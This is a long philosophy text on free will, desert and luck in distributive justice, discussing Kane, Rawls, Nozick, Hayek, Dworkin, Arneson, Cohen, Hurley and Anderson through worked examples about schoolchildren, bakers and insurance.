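Robert Kane's *The Significance of Free Will* (1996) gives the best-known account of free will that adds only chance to the ordinary causes in a person's mind. He thinks that only the difficult choices through which people form their characters need to be undetermined. In his example, a businesswoman hurrying to an important meeting sees an assault in an alley. She tries to make herself stop and help, and also tries to make herself go on to the meeting. The conflict stirs up chance events in her brain, so neither effort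 is certain to succeed. Whichever does, she will have done something she was trying to do, for reasons she accepts as her own. Kane compares this to a man who brings his arm down on a glass table to break it. If the table breaks, he is responsible, even if chance events in his nerves might have weakened the blow.

If Farid was torn in this way, Kane can say that Farid made himself into someone who leaves, and did not just discover that he was one. This would also stop Strawson's regress, because Farid could be responsible for a choice that forms his character without having already formed that character.

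Van Inwagen's replay argument applies here too, with a second Farid who has an identical past and makes the same two efforts but stays. Kane can reply that each is responsible for what he did because he was trying to do it. But both boys were trying to do both things, so their trying doesn't explain which effort succeeded. Pereboom and others call this the problem of the disappearing agent, because the agent does nothing further to settle what happens while both outcomes are still possible. This is especially a problem for anyone who thinks the boy who graduated deserves more than the boy who left.

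Other libertarians hold a view called agent causation, on which Farid himself, rather than events in his brain, causes his decision, and nothing causes him to do so. Pereboom doubts that people have this kind of control because it would require a coincidence. If physical laws set the chances of every event in people's bodies, then the free choices of millions of agents would have to match those chances in the long run, though nothing makes them match. Some defenders answer that there is no evidence that physical laws fix these chances regardless of what the person is doing.

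Levy and other critics also return to the second Farid. Even if both boys are agent-causes, nothing in their pasts explains why one caused himself to leave and the other caused himself to stay. A believer in agent causation can say that this is what it means for the choice to be up to them. That may be true, but it will not persuade anyone who found the first explanation inadequate.

Libertarians can accept that luck influences free choices. Hartman points out that luck in a person's character only contributes to what they do, whereas determinism would guarantee it. So libertarians can accept that Farid's dislike of school, which he never chose, made him likely to leave, as long as he could still have stayed.

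### Responsible people with unequal choices

Suppose that one of these accounts is right and that Farid is responsible for leaving school. His cousin Isla is as able as he is and wants the same things from life, but she goes to a better school. For either of them, passing the final exams is worth £20,000 and leaving now would bring in £12,000 in wages. At Isla's school, pupils like them have a 95 per cent chance of passing. Farid's school has lost half its teachers, and the chance there is 50 per cent. Staying is therefore worth

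0.95 × £20,000 = £19,000 to Isla, and 0.5 × £20,000 = £10,000 to Farid.

She stays in school and he leaves. Both easily pass Fischer and Ravizza's test of responsiveness to reasons, and each would have made the other's choice at the other's school. Because they respond to reasons, their unequal schools lead them to make unequal choices.

The political philosopher Brian Barry emphasised this kind of case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that people can be fully responsible for their choices while facing options that differ greatly in quality, so the resulting inequalities may still be unjust. If Isla earns twice as much as Farid at forty, most of the gap comes from their schools, even though both made their own choices.

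Even if Farid had gone to Isla's school and left because he was bored, we would still need a principle of stakes to decide how much worse off he should be as a result. Similarly, a referee decides whether a player committed a foul, but the rule book sets the penalty. Dennett thinks baseball's rules are fair because the players negotiated them and can revise them, and he sees the rules of praise and blame in much the same way. Waller answers that someone who dislikes football can take up backgammon, but can leave society only by becoming a hermit. Farid's willingness to keep working under the rules that set his pay is therefore weak evidence that they are fair.

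## The view that people may keep what their talents earn

Farid's pay depends partly on rules about who may keep what. People often defend the usual rules by saying they let everyone keep what their talents earn. Ana would probably agree. She learned to bake, her customers chose to buy from her and she cheated nobody, so she thinks the money is hers. The American philosopher John Rawls doubted this because he thought nobody deserves their talents.

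### Rawls's two lotteries

Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, considers a society with a free market and no legal barriers to any career. People's incomes there depend heavily on the class they were born into, their natural abilities and later accidents. Rawls objects that these influences are "arbitrary from a moral point of view". Philosophers call the distribution of class and natural ability the social lottery and the natural lottery, because nobody earns a good draw in either.

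Many people would correct only for the social lottery, so that equally able and motivated children have the same prospects whether their parents are rich or poor. Rawls thinks this position is unstable. Someone who minds that a child did better because her parents were rich should also mind that another did better because she was born with a good palate, since neither child brought about her advantage. He adds that even willingness to make an effort depends on a happy upbringing.

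He says the distribution of talent is a natural fact, neither just nor unjust, and that justice concerns what institutions do with it. He does not conclude that everyone should have the same income, or that society should hold talented people back. Under the difference principle he proposes, once everyone has the same basic liberties and a fair chance at every position, better-off people may have higher prospects only if this improves the prospects of the worst off.

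Suppose Jonas runs a bakery on Ana's street. He works the same hours but has an ordinary palate. Their society can choose among three sets of rules, which lead to these yearly incomes:

| Rules | Ana | Jonas |
|---|---|---|
| Equal pay | £22,000 | £22,000 |
| Untaxed market | £50,000 | £20,000 |
| Market with a tax that goes to the worse off | £44,000 | £26,000 |

Equal pay produces the smallest total because Ana stops inventing new loaves and both of them go home early. The difference principle favours the tax because Jonas does best under that arrangement. Rawls applies the principle to large social groups, but two bakers show how it works. Ana would still have £18,000 more than Jonas, and she may keep that difference if a higher tax would discourage her so much that he ended up with less. So she and Rawls disagree only about the £6,000 that the tax takes.

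Rawls describes this arrangement as an agreement to treat the distribution of talents as "in some respects a common asset". Ana's abilities still belong to her alone, and she has a right to whatever she can earn with them under fair rules. But Rawls denies that she has a right to whichever rules would earn her the most.

### What follows if talents are undeserved

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick pointed out that Rawls's claim that nobody deserves their talents could serve two different arguments. The positive argument says that inequalities resulting from undeserved talents are unjust, so society ought to remove them. The negative argument only answers an objection. If Ana says that she deserves the £6,000 because she deserves her talent, Rawls can reply that she doesn't deserve her talent. That reply defeats this objection to the tax but doesn't give a reason for imposing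 it.

Nozick tries several ways of completing the positive argument. In one version, people should have only what they deserve, and anything partly due to an undeserved talent is itself undeserved. Rawls can't use this version, because he rejects the idea that income should follow moral desert. His own principle also lets Ana earn £18,000 more than Jonas because of a palate she doesn't deserve. In a second version, a difference in income is arbitrary if something arbitrary helps to explain it. This would also rule out Ana's extra £18,000.

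The most promising version of the argument against this view starts from the premise that incomes should be equal unless there is a moral reason for a difference. Helping the worst off is such a reason, which fits the difference principle well, but being born with a better palate is not. Nozick asks why equality should be the starting point. Someone who goes to one cinema instead of the one next door doesn't owe the second owner an explanation. A government that hands out benefits may have to justify treating people differently, but most income in a free society comes from many separate exchanges, and nobody decides the overall distribution.

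The cinema example is convincing about customers but less so about the law, because governments set the rules on tax, contracts and bankruptcy for everyone at once. Rawls says that the social system is "a pattern of human action", not something people must simply put up with. If a government chooses the untaxed market, Jonas can fairly ask why. Leaving the market alone therefore needs a justification too, though this does not show that the justification must start from equality.

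Nozick also points out that "arbitrary" is ambiguous. It can mean that there is no moral reason why something is as it is, or that nothing of moral importance follows from it. There was no moral reason why a particular sperm fertilized the egg each person came from, yet every person matters morally. So Ana's palate could be arbitrary in the first sense and still give her a claim to what she earns with it. I think this is Nozick's strongest point against the positive argument, because it shows that the argument needs a further premise.

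Rawls could reply that he never meant the lotteries to prove his principles. His main argument is about what principles people would agree to if they did not know their own class or talents. Nozick compares these people to students who must divide a fixed total of marks before they learn how they did. The students would probably give everyone the same mark. Since they think only of their own interests, they would have no reason to give the top mark to the best student rather than the worst. Nozick concludes that Rawls's procedure ignores any claims people already have, and treats what they have produced as if it were manna from heaven.

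This seems right about marks, which are meant to reflect how well each student did. Incomes are like marks only if people have claims to particular incomes before anyone settles the rules, as Nozick believes they do.

### Entitled without deserving

Ana could reply to the negative argument that she deserves her earnings even though she does not deserve her palate. Nozick sees nothing wrong with this, because he thinks a painter can earn the right to keep a picture without having earned the talent that went into it. He says it need not be true that "the foundations underlying desert are themselves deserved, all the way down". If they had to be, Ana would need to deserve her hands and her birth, and nobody could deserve anything. Like Hurley's objection to the regression principle, this argument will not persuade skeptics, but most people who call Ana lucky are not skeptics.

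Her other answer does not mention desert. The grandchild who inherited a fortune was entitled to it by law without deserving it. Nozick has in mind a moral kind of entitlement, which the law can violate. One of his arguments, applied to Ana, goes roughly like this:

1. Ana is entitled to her natural talents.
2. If she is entitled to something, she is entitled to whatever comes from it by a fair process, such as voluntary exchange.
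3. Her income comes from her talents by such a process.

It follows that Ana is entitled to her income, whether or not she deserves her talents. If the premises are true, the negative argument does not answer every objection to the tax, because it removes only one of the reasons she could give for keeping the money.

Rawls accepts something close to the first premise, since he says people have a right to their natural abilities, but he would reject the second. He thinks Ana is entitled to what she earns under fair rules, and whether the untaxed market is fair is the point in dispute. Nozick notes that anyone who thinks people can have a right to the fruits of others' labour will deny a similar premise. So the argument shows how Ana could be entitled to the £6,000, but gives a Rawlsian little reason to believe that she is.

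The premises rest on the idea that individuals own themselves, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick* entry describes as part of his libertarianism. Self-ownership gives Ana a strong case against anyone who tried to force her to bake. It less clearly entitles her to the full market price of her bread, which also depends on farmers, millers, contract law, and how many other good bakers there are. Rawls stresses that talents produce more when people with different ones work together.

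Nozick also objects that treating talents as a common asset treats talented people as resources for others. Rawls could reply that the scheme shares the benefits of Ana's talent without using Ana herself. Nozick doubts that we can separate people from their abilities so sharply, or that Ana should be comforted that only her abilities are a means to other people's ends. He adds that her customers already benefit from her talent, since otherwise they would shop elsewhere, and asks what justifies taking more.

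Rawls answers that everyone's wellbeing depends on cooperation, and that Jonas can be expected to cooperate willingly only on reasonable terms. Ana has already gained from advantages to which she had no prior claim. This is a reason for the tax, but it rests on a claim about fair cooperation that does not follow merely from her talent being luck.

Nozick also objects that Rawls says nothing about how people choose to develop their talents. Ana's palate would have earned her little if she had not spent years practising. Nozick thinks that if Rawls attributes her practice to her upbringing, he undermines his own theory, which gives great weight to people's choices and dignity. This is a fair warning, but Rawls needs only the weaker claim that practice does not entitle Ana to any particular set of rules.

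### Rewards for contribution or effort

Neither Rawls nor Nozick thinks that income should follow desert. Nozick thinks that if Ana gives her savings to an idle nephew, he is entitled to them whether or not he deserves them. Desert theorists, by contrast, think justice requires that people get what they deserve. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the kind of luck that matters to them is people having things they do not deserve, so what counts as luck depends on what makes people deserving.

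Some desert theorists, such as Thomas Mulligan, think income should reflect what people contribute. Others, such as George Sher, have argued that hard work can make people deserving. On the effort view, the whole £30,000 gap between Ana and Jonas in the untaxed market is luck, because they work the same hours. On the contribution view, Ana may deserve all of it, even though she did nothing to acquire her palate. Money she inherited would still be luck, because she contributed nothing to earn it.

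So only the contribution view supports letting people keep what their talents earn. An effort theorist has a reason to close even the £18,000 gap that Rawls would allow, although she might leave it open to preserve incentives.

It also matters whether desert is comparative. Suppose a flour shortage halves both bakers' incomes in the untaxed market, to £25,000 and £10,000. Both have had bad luck if each deserves a certain amount for what they did, but not if what matters is how their incomes compare, because Ana still earns two and a half times as much as Jonas.

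Competition poses a problem for the contribution view. Suppose two equally gifted bakers open nearby and Ana's income falls to £35,000, though her bread is as good as before. If she now contributes less because the town would miss her less, how much she deserves depends on where other people open bakeries. If she contributes as much as before, her income was never a good measure of her contribution, and she can't cite the market price as proof of what she deserves.

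### Hayek on merit and value

The economist Friedrich Hayek defended markets without claiming that they give people what they deserve. In *The Constitution of Liberty*, he distinguishes the merit of an action, or what makes it praiseworthy, from its value to other people. Markets pay for value, and a lucky invention is worth as much as one that took decades of painful work. A fine voice is also valuable, but nobody earns credit for being born with one, and Hayek says the same about a good upbringing.

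Hayek does not regret that earnings often fail to match merit. To reward merit, someone would have to know what each person knew, how hard she found the work and how well she used her chances. Hayek thinks nobody knows enough to do this, which is also his main reason for letting people make their own decisions. He adds that we want people to be as useful as possible with as little sacrifice as possible, so we do not really want them to maximise merit.

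In *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, Hayek compares the market to a game of skill and chance. The players can insist that nobody cheats, but it makes no sense to ask that the result be just. People learn from prices where their work is wanted. If nobody buys Jonas's bread, he learns from his low income that he should try something else, however hard he has worked. Hayek therefore accepts that some people will suffer undeserved disappointments.

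The case against Ana's deserving her success does little to weaken this defence, since Hayek never says that she deserves it. But he also gives her a weaker claim to her earnings than Nozick does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* entry notes that Hayek was unsympathetic to natural rights theory. He defends the market largely because it improves most people's prospects and protects their freedom to choose what to do. Ana can't easily use that argument against a modest tax that harms neither their prospects nor their freedom. Hayek favours public provision for the weak, the infirm and victims of disasters, but he opposes trying to give everyone their just share.

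His reason is that only deliberate acts can be just or unjust, and nobody designed the distribution of income. He admits that many market outcomes would be very unjust if someone had allocated them on purpose. But he also says that "we consent to retain, and agree to enforce" the rules that produce them. If so, keeping the rules is a deliberate act, and people can foresee that it will leave someone in Jonas's position, though not who it will be. It therefore seems reasonable to ask whether keeping them is just.

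Hayek thought it a misfortune that writers such as Samuel Smiles and Horatio Alger had defended markets by saying that they reward the deserving. He thought a society in which everyone took a high income as proof of merit would be much harder on people who failed. Popular defenders of markets often make the same argument as Smiles and Alger, and Hayek's views are easy to confuse with those of his political admirers. Lister, in *Mirage of Social Justice*, recounts a report that Margaret Thatcher, soon after becoming leader of Britain's Conservatives, held up Hayek's *The Constitution of Liberty* and said that it was what they believed.

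Yet he also thought that believing in earned success was useful. He writes that a man's conviction that he owes everything to his own efforts and abilities "may be largely false", but tends to make him more energetic and careful. By 1976 he called it a "real dilemma" whether to encourage young people to think that they will succeed if they really try. Those who try and fail may find the idea a bitter joke. Still, he suspected that within a single trade, income follows ability and hard work more closely than people usually admit, and that luck matters more for differences between trades.

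Hayek doesn't measure how useful the belief is. The dilemma also seems less severe if we separate two beliefs. Dora, who set two alarms to cure her laziness, needed to think that getting up would improve her chances, but not that people who earn less than she does had stayed in bed. The first belief is often true and can motivate people without the second.

### What an opponent still has to show

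The fact that Ana doesn't deserve her palate weakens one defence of her income, but it does not explain why she should be taxed for Jonas's benefit. Some opponents will say that Jonas needs the money more, which would be a reason even if Ana had earned her palate. Others, like Rawls, will appeal to fair terms of cooperation.

A third reason is again about luck. In *Distributive Luck*, Knight (2012) notes that Rawls says little about why talent and class are morally arbitrary, and doesn't give an obvious answer, which is that nobody chooses them. To justify the tax this way, the opponent must also show that it is unfair for Jonas to be worse off because of something he did not choose. Nozick would deny this, and the lotteries alone do not prove it.

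The opponent also has to explain why the tax does not take something that already belongs to Ana. The best reply is probably that how much of the price of a loaf is hers depends on rules about property and exchange, and that people may ask whether those rules are fair. This would not satisfy someone who thinks people fully own their talents and earnings before any government exists, so the opponent must argue against that view directly.

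The contribution theorist already accepts that Ana was lucky to have a good palate, so repeating this is no objection. An opponent has to show that unearned ability makes a contribution less deserving, or that market incomes are a poor measure of contribution. The second claim is easier to defend, but it would more readily justify correcting particular incomes than a general transfer to the worst off.

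Hayek's warning about officials who judge merit is easier to answer. A general tax and a payment to everyone on a low income would not require anyone to find out how hard Jonas had tried. But the tax would have to let prices keep guiding people's work. Economists would have to work out how high it could go before Jonas began to lose from it.

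## The view that society should offset bad luck but not bad choices

One reason for taxing Ana to help Jonas was that it is unfair for him to be worse off because of something he did not choose. Several philosophers have built a theory of justice, called luck egalitarianism, on this idea. They hold that it is unjust for some people to be worse off than others through no choice or fault of their own. On this view, if Eric is poorer than Ana only because he stays in bed, the gap between them is not unjust.

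Rawls's difference principle makes no exception for bad choices, because it depends on how little the worst off have and not on how they came to have it. Brouwer and Kloeg (2025), in *Luck egalitarianism*, describe a common complaint that Rawls would make people support others who could work but don't. The American philosopher Ronald Dworkin offered an alternative in two 1981 articles. G. A. Cohen, another leading egalitarian, credited him with bringing into egalitarianism "the most powerful idea in the arsenal of the anti-egalitarian right", that of choice and responsibility. Dworkin later rejected the label "luck egalitarian", which Elizabeth Anderson had coined to criticise the view.

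### Shares and meteorites

Dworkin distinguished two kinds of luck. Option luck is how "deliberate and calculated gambles turn out", when someone accepts a risk that she should have anticipated and could have declined. Brute luck is how other risks turn out. Someone who buys shares that rise has good option luck, while someone hit by a meteorite without warning has bad brute luck. Jonas's ordinary palate is also bad brute luck, because he never gambled on having it.

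On Dworkin's view, people with bad option luck have no claim to help in the name of equality, provided that everyone started with equal resources. An investor who loses money accepted the possibility of loss as "the fair price of the possibility of gain" (quoted in Knight 2013, *Luck Egalitarianism*). Dworkin adds that if winners had to share with losers, nobody would gamble, and even the losers would miss out on a kind of life they preferred. This is convincing for casinos but less so for risks that people take for reasons other than the chance of winning. People would presumably still climb mountains if mountaineers paid a special tax to compensate those who have accidents, and *Egalitarianism, option luck* finds such a tax not totally unreasonable.

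To illustrate brute luck, Dworkin imagines two similar people, one of whom suddenly goes blind. Nothing in the life she chose required her to run that risk without the other person's help, so she has a claim to some of that person's resources. Dworkin then has to say how large the claim is.

### The auction

Dworkin begins by imagining shipwreck survivors who land on an uninhabited island and want to divide its resources equally. He proposes that a division is equal only if nobody would afterwards prefer someone else's bundle of goods to their own. He calls this the envy test, though it concerns which bundle people would prefer, not whether they feel envious.

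A division can pass the test and still be unfair. If an official traded everything on the island for plovers' eggs and claret and handed out identical portions, nobody would prefer another bundle, but someone who dislikes both would have good reason to complain. Dworkin therefore gives everyone the same number of clamshells and lets them bid for what they want. Anyone may ask the auctioneer to split a lot, and the bidding repeats until nobody wants another round.

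An example in Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2019), a set of course notes, involves two bidders, Bob and John, six baskets of eggs and six bottles of wine. If each bidder has 90 clamshells, and a basket costs 20 and a bottle 10, Bob can buy four baskets and one bottle, and John two baskets and five bottles. Each could have afforded the other's bundle, so neither prefers it. If baskets and bottles both cost 15, Bob can buy four baskets and two bottles, and John two baskets and four bottles, and again neither prefers the other's bundle. Both divisions pass the envy test, so it can't determine which set of prices to use, though Bob would prefer the second and John the first.

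People who want what everyone wants get less of it, because the price they pay reflects what others give up. Pomona College's *Dworkin's Auction* (2023) gives the example of a tiny apartment in Manhattan, which by this measure could equal a large ranch in Wyoming. Dworkin needs a market to define an equal share, although people usually blame markets for inequality.

But Dworkin can't put people's talents up for auction with the land. Others would bid high for Ana's working hours because she bakes so well, and she would have to spend most of her clamshells to buy back her own time. Jonas could buy his cheaply. Dworkin called this the slavery of the talented, and Arneson (1989), in *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare*, uses it to argue against equalising resources at all. Dworkin instead leaves people in charge of their own time and deals with talent and disability through insurance.

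### Turning accidents into gambles

After the auction the islanders farm, trade and fall ill, and soon some would gladly swap bundles with others. If a gamble caused the difference between them, Dworkin counts the gamble as part of the bundle. Two people who enter a casino with the same money and place the same bet therefore have equal bundles, even if one leaves with far more chips.

Insurance allows him to treat some accidents in the same way. Suppose 1,000 adults each have a 2 per cent chance of going blind, and an insurer offers cover of £50,000 for a premium of £1,000. If everyone buys it, the insurer collects

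1,000 × £1,000 = £1,000,000.

About 20 people go blind, and paying them £50,000 each also costs £1,000,000. A real insurer would charge a little more to cover its own costs. Someone who would rather spend the £1,000 on a holiday can decline the insurance. If she then goes blind, the blindness is still bad brute luck, since she could not have avoided the risk. But she has £50,000 less than an insured blind person receives, and that shortfall is option luck because she could have bought the insurance. Dworkin thinks equality does not require anyone to make up the difference, which critics call harsh.

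This argument works only if the insurance policy is worth buying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if no affordable policy could make up for blindness, a blind person's disadvantage remains partly a matter of brute luck, whatever she decided about insurance.

Now suppose that 20 of the 1,000 were blind from birth. No insurer will sell them a useful policy, because they are already blind. Dworkin asks how much cover people would have bought on average if they had all faced the same risk without knowing who would be blind. If the answer is £50,000, the state taxes everyone £1,000 and pays each blind person £50,000.

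The imagined buyers know their ambitions and what these cost to pursue. According to Pomona College's *Dworkin Notes for September 24*, they do not know whether they have a handicap or whether their skills will be in demand. So they can also insure against earning little, which is how Jonas comes to have a claim on Ana. Dworkin applies the same idea to medicine. Crooked Timber's *Justice in health care* (2004) sets out a version in which people start with fair shares of wealth and know what very good doctors know about treatments and their costs, but do not know their own risks. A society should then provide roughly the care that such people would buy.

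The method also limits what others owe. Cover of £500,000 would cost each person 0.02 × £500,000 = £10,000. If people who might turn out to be blind would not pay that much, Dworkin thinks blind people cannot demand that everyone else pay it. A principle that always put the worst off first would have no such limit, and could require huge sacrifices for very small benefits.

### A policy nobody bought

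A woman blind from birth never actually chose £50,000 of insurance cover. Even if real choices make unequal outcomes fair, it is not obvious why an imaginary one should. Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2017) concedes that hypothetical insurance does not turn brute luck into option luck as real insurance does, and says that Dworkin thought it was as close as we can get. Pomona College's *Philosophy, Politics, & Economics 160* records a bolder reply, that the woman's bundle includes the cheap policy she would have chosen, so she does not really prefer anyone else's bundle, but calls it unclear how a choice she never made could show that she would not swap.

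That doubt seems justified, because she may well want to swap. It would be better to defend the imaginary market as a way to estimate a fair payment, without claiming that she agreed to it. Similarly, estimating what a house would sell for does not commit its owner to selling. But the state cannot know how much cover each person would have bought, so it has to use an average. If the average is £50,000, a cautious person who would have paid for £100,000 of cover receives only £50,000. The average policy might also be too small to pay for adequate food and housing.

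Michael Otsuka objects to Dworkin that the envy test should apply after people's luck is known. He and Andrew Williams, who defends Dworkin, debate this in *Equality, Ambition and Insurance*. Otsuka imagines that everyone is equally likely to develop a horrible mental illness, and that expensive insurance pays only for a treatment that barely works. Then someone discovers a miracle cure, which cheap insurance covers. Otsuka thinks this brings society much closer to equality. But on Dworkin's view equality has not improved at all, because people had an equal chance to insure both before and after the discovery.

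Dworkin accepts this consequence. He says equality requires that people be "equally situated with respect to risk", not that they be equally well off once they know the results. Andrew Williams adds that we can wish for a world with the cure, and even call it more just, without thinking that people treated each other unjustly before anyone could have cured the illness. This seems a reasonable answer to the example. Dworkin's side can also object that Otsuka's standard requires "mutually shared misery" where nothing can fully compensate the victims. Otsuka can say that other values outweigh equality in such cases, but Dworkin cannot, because he regards equality as the supreme political virtue.

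Andrew Williams also questions why critics accept inequalities from gambling but not from illness. The usual explanation is that people can avoid gambling, but someone who refuses to gamble still risks ending up worse off than those who gamble and win. If an inequality is unfair whenever people could not avoid the risk of being worse off, then the inequality between winning gamblers and people who don't gamble is unfair too. Some luck egalitarians accept this and would offset option luck as well.

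### Opportunity for welfare

Richard Arneson and Cohen agree with Dworkin that justice should offset bad luck but not bad choices, though they think he is wrong to look only at people's resources. Arneson starts from welfare, by which he means how far someone satisfies the self-interested preferences she would have if she thought clearly and had full information.

Equal welfare would be a poor aim in itself. Arneson describes two people with the same tastes and abilities who gamble for high stakes, leaving one rich and the other poor, and someone else who gives up much of her own satisfaction to save whales. No one has treated the poor gambler or the whale-saver unequally, so Arneson proposes that people should have equal opportunities for welfare instead. He pictures each person at the start of adult life facing a branching tree of choices, each with its possible outcomes. Opportunities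 are equal if everyone's best course has the same expected welfare, and the same is true of their second-best courses, their third-best courses and so on.

Farid and Isla, the cousins at unequal schools, fail this test. If money stands in for welfare, her best option was worth £19,000 and his was worth only £12,000. He therefore has a claim to help even though he was responsible for his choice. If his school had been as good as hers and he had still left, he would have no such claim.

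People with the same options can also differ in how well they can choose between them or stick to a plan. Arneson wants society to adjust for these differences unless people are responsible for them. His examples, in a 1995 postscript, are guardrails at cliff edges, which protect inattentive walkers but do nothing for careful ones, and compulsory saving for old age, which helps people who are bad at planning. These measures would help Dora at twenty, before she had set any alarms. Dworkin's insurance market would help her only if people would have insured against being like her.

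### Cohen's cut

In *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, Cohen (1989) argues that egalitarians should not consider only resources or only welfare. Tiny Tim, the disabled boy in Dickens, is so cheerful that he has more opportunity for happiness than most people. Egalitarians would still give him a wheelchair, so they care about more than welfare. Cohen also imagines a man who can move his arms better than most people but suffers severe pain afterwards, which an expensive medicine would prevent. Egalitarians would pay for the medicine too. Since the man can already move his arms, their reason must be his pain, which is a matter of welfare.

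Cohen himself proposes equal access to advantage, which includes both resources and welfare. He admits he has no systematic account of how to combine them. He mainly wants to separate what people are responsible for from bad luck, whereas Dworkin separates people's resources from their preferences.

The two divisions lead to different results for expensive tastes. Louis, an example of Dworkin's, has trained himself to need old claret and plovers' eggs before he is as content as other people. Dworkin refuses to subsidise him because he thinks justice does not require subsidies for expensive tastes. Cohen refuses because Louis chose to acquire his. They disagree about Paul, who loves photography but cannot afford it, while Fred loves fishing, which is cheap. Paul could afford to fish as easily as Fred, so the envy test shows no unfairness. But Paul hates fishing and cannot help it, so Cohen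 would subsidise his photography, much as towns subsidise leisure centres.

Dworkin makes an exception for cravings that people wish they did not have, which he treats as handicaps. Cohen replies that someone with an expensive taste in music usually wants to keep it but wishes it were cheaper. Such a person can accept the taste as part of who he is and still regard its price as bad luck.

Many believers never chose their faith, and some feel guilty because of it. It would be odd for them to ask the state for compensation, so Cohen adds that a disadvantage is not bad luck if the person would choose it given the chance. A believer would not wish her guilt away, because she thinks it is the right response to what she has done. Arneson's example of two tribes shows the limit of this exception. Each tribe performs ceremonies with a drug made from a different cactus, and the price of one cactus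 suddenly rises. The members of the tribe that uses it would not give up their ceremony, but they would gladly avoid the higher price, so they still have a claim to compensation.

Knight (2009), in *Egalitarian Justice and Valuational Judgment*, reports that Cohen later came to think even a chosen expensive taste can deserve compensation if it rests on a judgement about what is valuable. Cohen's reason was that it is unreasonable to expect people not to develop such tastes. On this view, Louis would seem to have a claim to compensation if he took up claret because he judged it to be excellent. That is hard to reconcile with a division between choice and luck, and it gives some support to Dworkin's simpler rule.

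Cohen's original version fits better than Dworkin's with the idea that nobody should be worse off through bad luck. But to apply it, officials would have to know whether Paul could have learned to like fishing. Cohen jokes about a visitor from the Ministry of Equality who asks, "Are you, by any chance, unusually happy today?" He treats such intrusion as a reason to stop short of full equality rather than to equalise something else. Arneson similarly allows that governments may have to use income or resources as a rough guide.

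### Hurley's two islands

Susan Hurley, who rejected the regression principle, also doubted that opposition to luck could be a reason for equality. She imagines two people stranded on separate islands, one of which happens to be fertile and the other barren. A powerful outsider then dumps a shipload of fertiliser on the barren island, and the two people become equally well off. Neither of them had control over the outsider, so their equality is as much a matter of luck for them as their inequality was. A storm that ruined the fertile island would also have made them equal by luck.

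If equality can be as much a matter of luck as inequality, then equality cannot consist in removing luck or be justified by its removal. In a 2001 exchange with Arneson, Hurley argues that luck can help determine what justice requires us to redistribute, but not how we should distribute it.

One answer is that egalitarians want to remove the differences that luck makes between people, not luck itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to affirmative action, which can offset the effect of sexism on university admissions without getting rid of sexism. On this reading, the fertiliser does what egalitarians want.

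Cohen accepts that he cannot defend his view by saying that it opposes luck, because opposing luck is part of the view itself. Utilitarians, similarly, cannot defend utilitarianism by saying that it promotes utility. Cohen also thinks that equality can be unfair for the same reason as inequality, when people's incomes do not match their choices. For example, Ana and Eric might have the same income although she works and he chooses to stay in bed.

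Arneson starts from equality and uses responsibility to explain when it is acceptable to depart from it. He says it is fitting to hold people responsible for the foreseeable results of their voluntary choices. The islanders have made no choices that would justify a difference, so they should be equal.

These answers show that luck egalitarianism is coherent, but they also involve accepting much of Hurley's point. Nozick asked why equality should be the starting point, and "because inequality is a matter of luck" doesn't answer him if equality can be a matter of luck too. *Hurley on egalitarianism and the luck-neutralizing aim* (Lippert-Rasmussen, 2005) suggests that offsetting only bad luck would provide a better justification, since it doesn't simply assume that we should aim for equality. But it is hard to say what makes luck bad. If it is bad to have less than other people, equality is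 the standard again, but if it is bad to have less than some fixed amount, the argument doesn't apply to people who have more than that.

### If nobody is responsible

How much luck egalitarians would redistribute depends on how much people are responsible for. Arneson says that if hard determinism is true, meaning that determinism is true and rules out responsibility, equal opportunity for welfare amounts to equal welfare. Having less than others is then always bad luck. Saul Smilansky and most other writers on the question think that luck egalitarianism in general would also require plain equality in that case. Ben and Eric would then have equal claims to help.

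Zofia Stemplowska disagrees that the collapse must follow. It does seem avoidable, because there can be reasons that do not depend on basic desert for letting people bear the consequences of their choices. The islanders might all prefer to decide for themselves whether to spend £1,000 on insurance or a holiday. That preference would be a reason to let their decisions stand even if determinism were true and ruled out basic responsibility.

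Dworkin tries to avoid the free will debate. As Knight explains, he puts the line between choice and luck where people put it in their own lives. Even someone who believed in hard determinism would still distinguish what she chose from what happened to her. This is probably true, but skeptics such as Strawson already accept it and deny that it shows anyone is responsible. So Dworkin has to claim that justice should follow the distinction people live by, whether or not philosophers can justify it.

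Arneson and Cohen leave the question to the philosophy of free will. Some critics say that their view gets much of its appeal from the assumption that people make undetermined choices, as libertarians about free will believe. Knight replies that the view does not assume people have any particular amount of responsibility and is compatible with their having none.

Even if the distinction between luck and choice collapsed completely, that would not require equal pay. Cohen says that people should be as equal as other values allow, so he can accept some inequality if removing it would make everyone much poorer. Skepticism about responsibility leads to equality only if one also thinks it unjust for luck to leave some people worse off than others, which Hayek denies.

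## The view that equal standing matters more than luck

Luck egalitarians need to know how people came to be badly off before they can decide who has a claim to help. The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson thinks this makes justice depend on the wrong thing. In *What Is the Point of Equality?*, Anderson (1999) argues that equality is about how people treat one another, not about compensating them for luck. According to the introduction to an interview with her (Anderson, 2014), she coined the term "luck egalitarianism" only to name the view she was rejecting.

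She agrees that nobody deserves their genes or their parents, but points out that movements for equality have mostly opposed racism, sexism, caste and class, systems in which some people could command others, exclude them or treat them with contempt. Their members wanted to live as equals, and evening out everyone's talents would not have given them that. She calls her view democratic equality, and it belongs to a wider family of views called relational egalitarianism.

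### What citizens owe one another

Democratic equality guarantees everyone lifelong access to whatever they need to live as an equal. Anderson describes this in terms of capabilities, an idea she takes from the economist Amartya Sen. A person's capabilities are the things she is really able to do and be, given her body, her money and her surroundings. Two people with the same income can have very different capabilities if one of them cannot walk and the buses have no ramps.

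Anderson doesn't want to equalise every capability, since being bad at cards doesn't make anyone an inferior. She wants to guarantee what people need to function as human beings (food, shelter, medical care), as workers (education, a choice of occupation, fair pay) and as citizens (votes, free speech, the ability to appear in public without shame). Everyone must have the same number of votes, but for most things an adequate level is enough. People are guaranteed only access to these things, so an able-bodied adult may have to take a job to get a decent income. But no one can lose the guarantee through a bad gamble or sign it away.

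Eric, who stayed in bed, and Ben, whose street the city closed, therefore have the same claim to health care, housing and a chance at decent work. That claim doesn't entitle either of them to have others restore his bakery. If Anderson is right, people can work out much of what they owe one another without deciding how much of anyone's success was luck.

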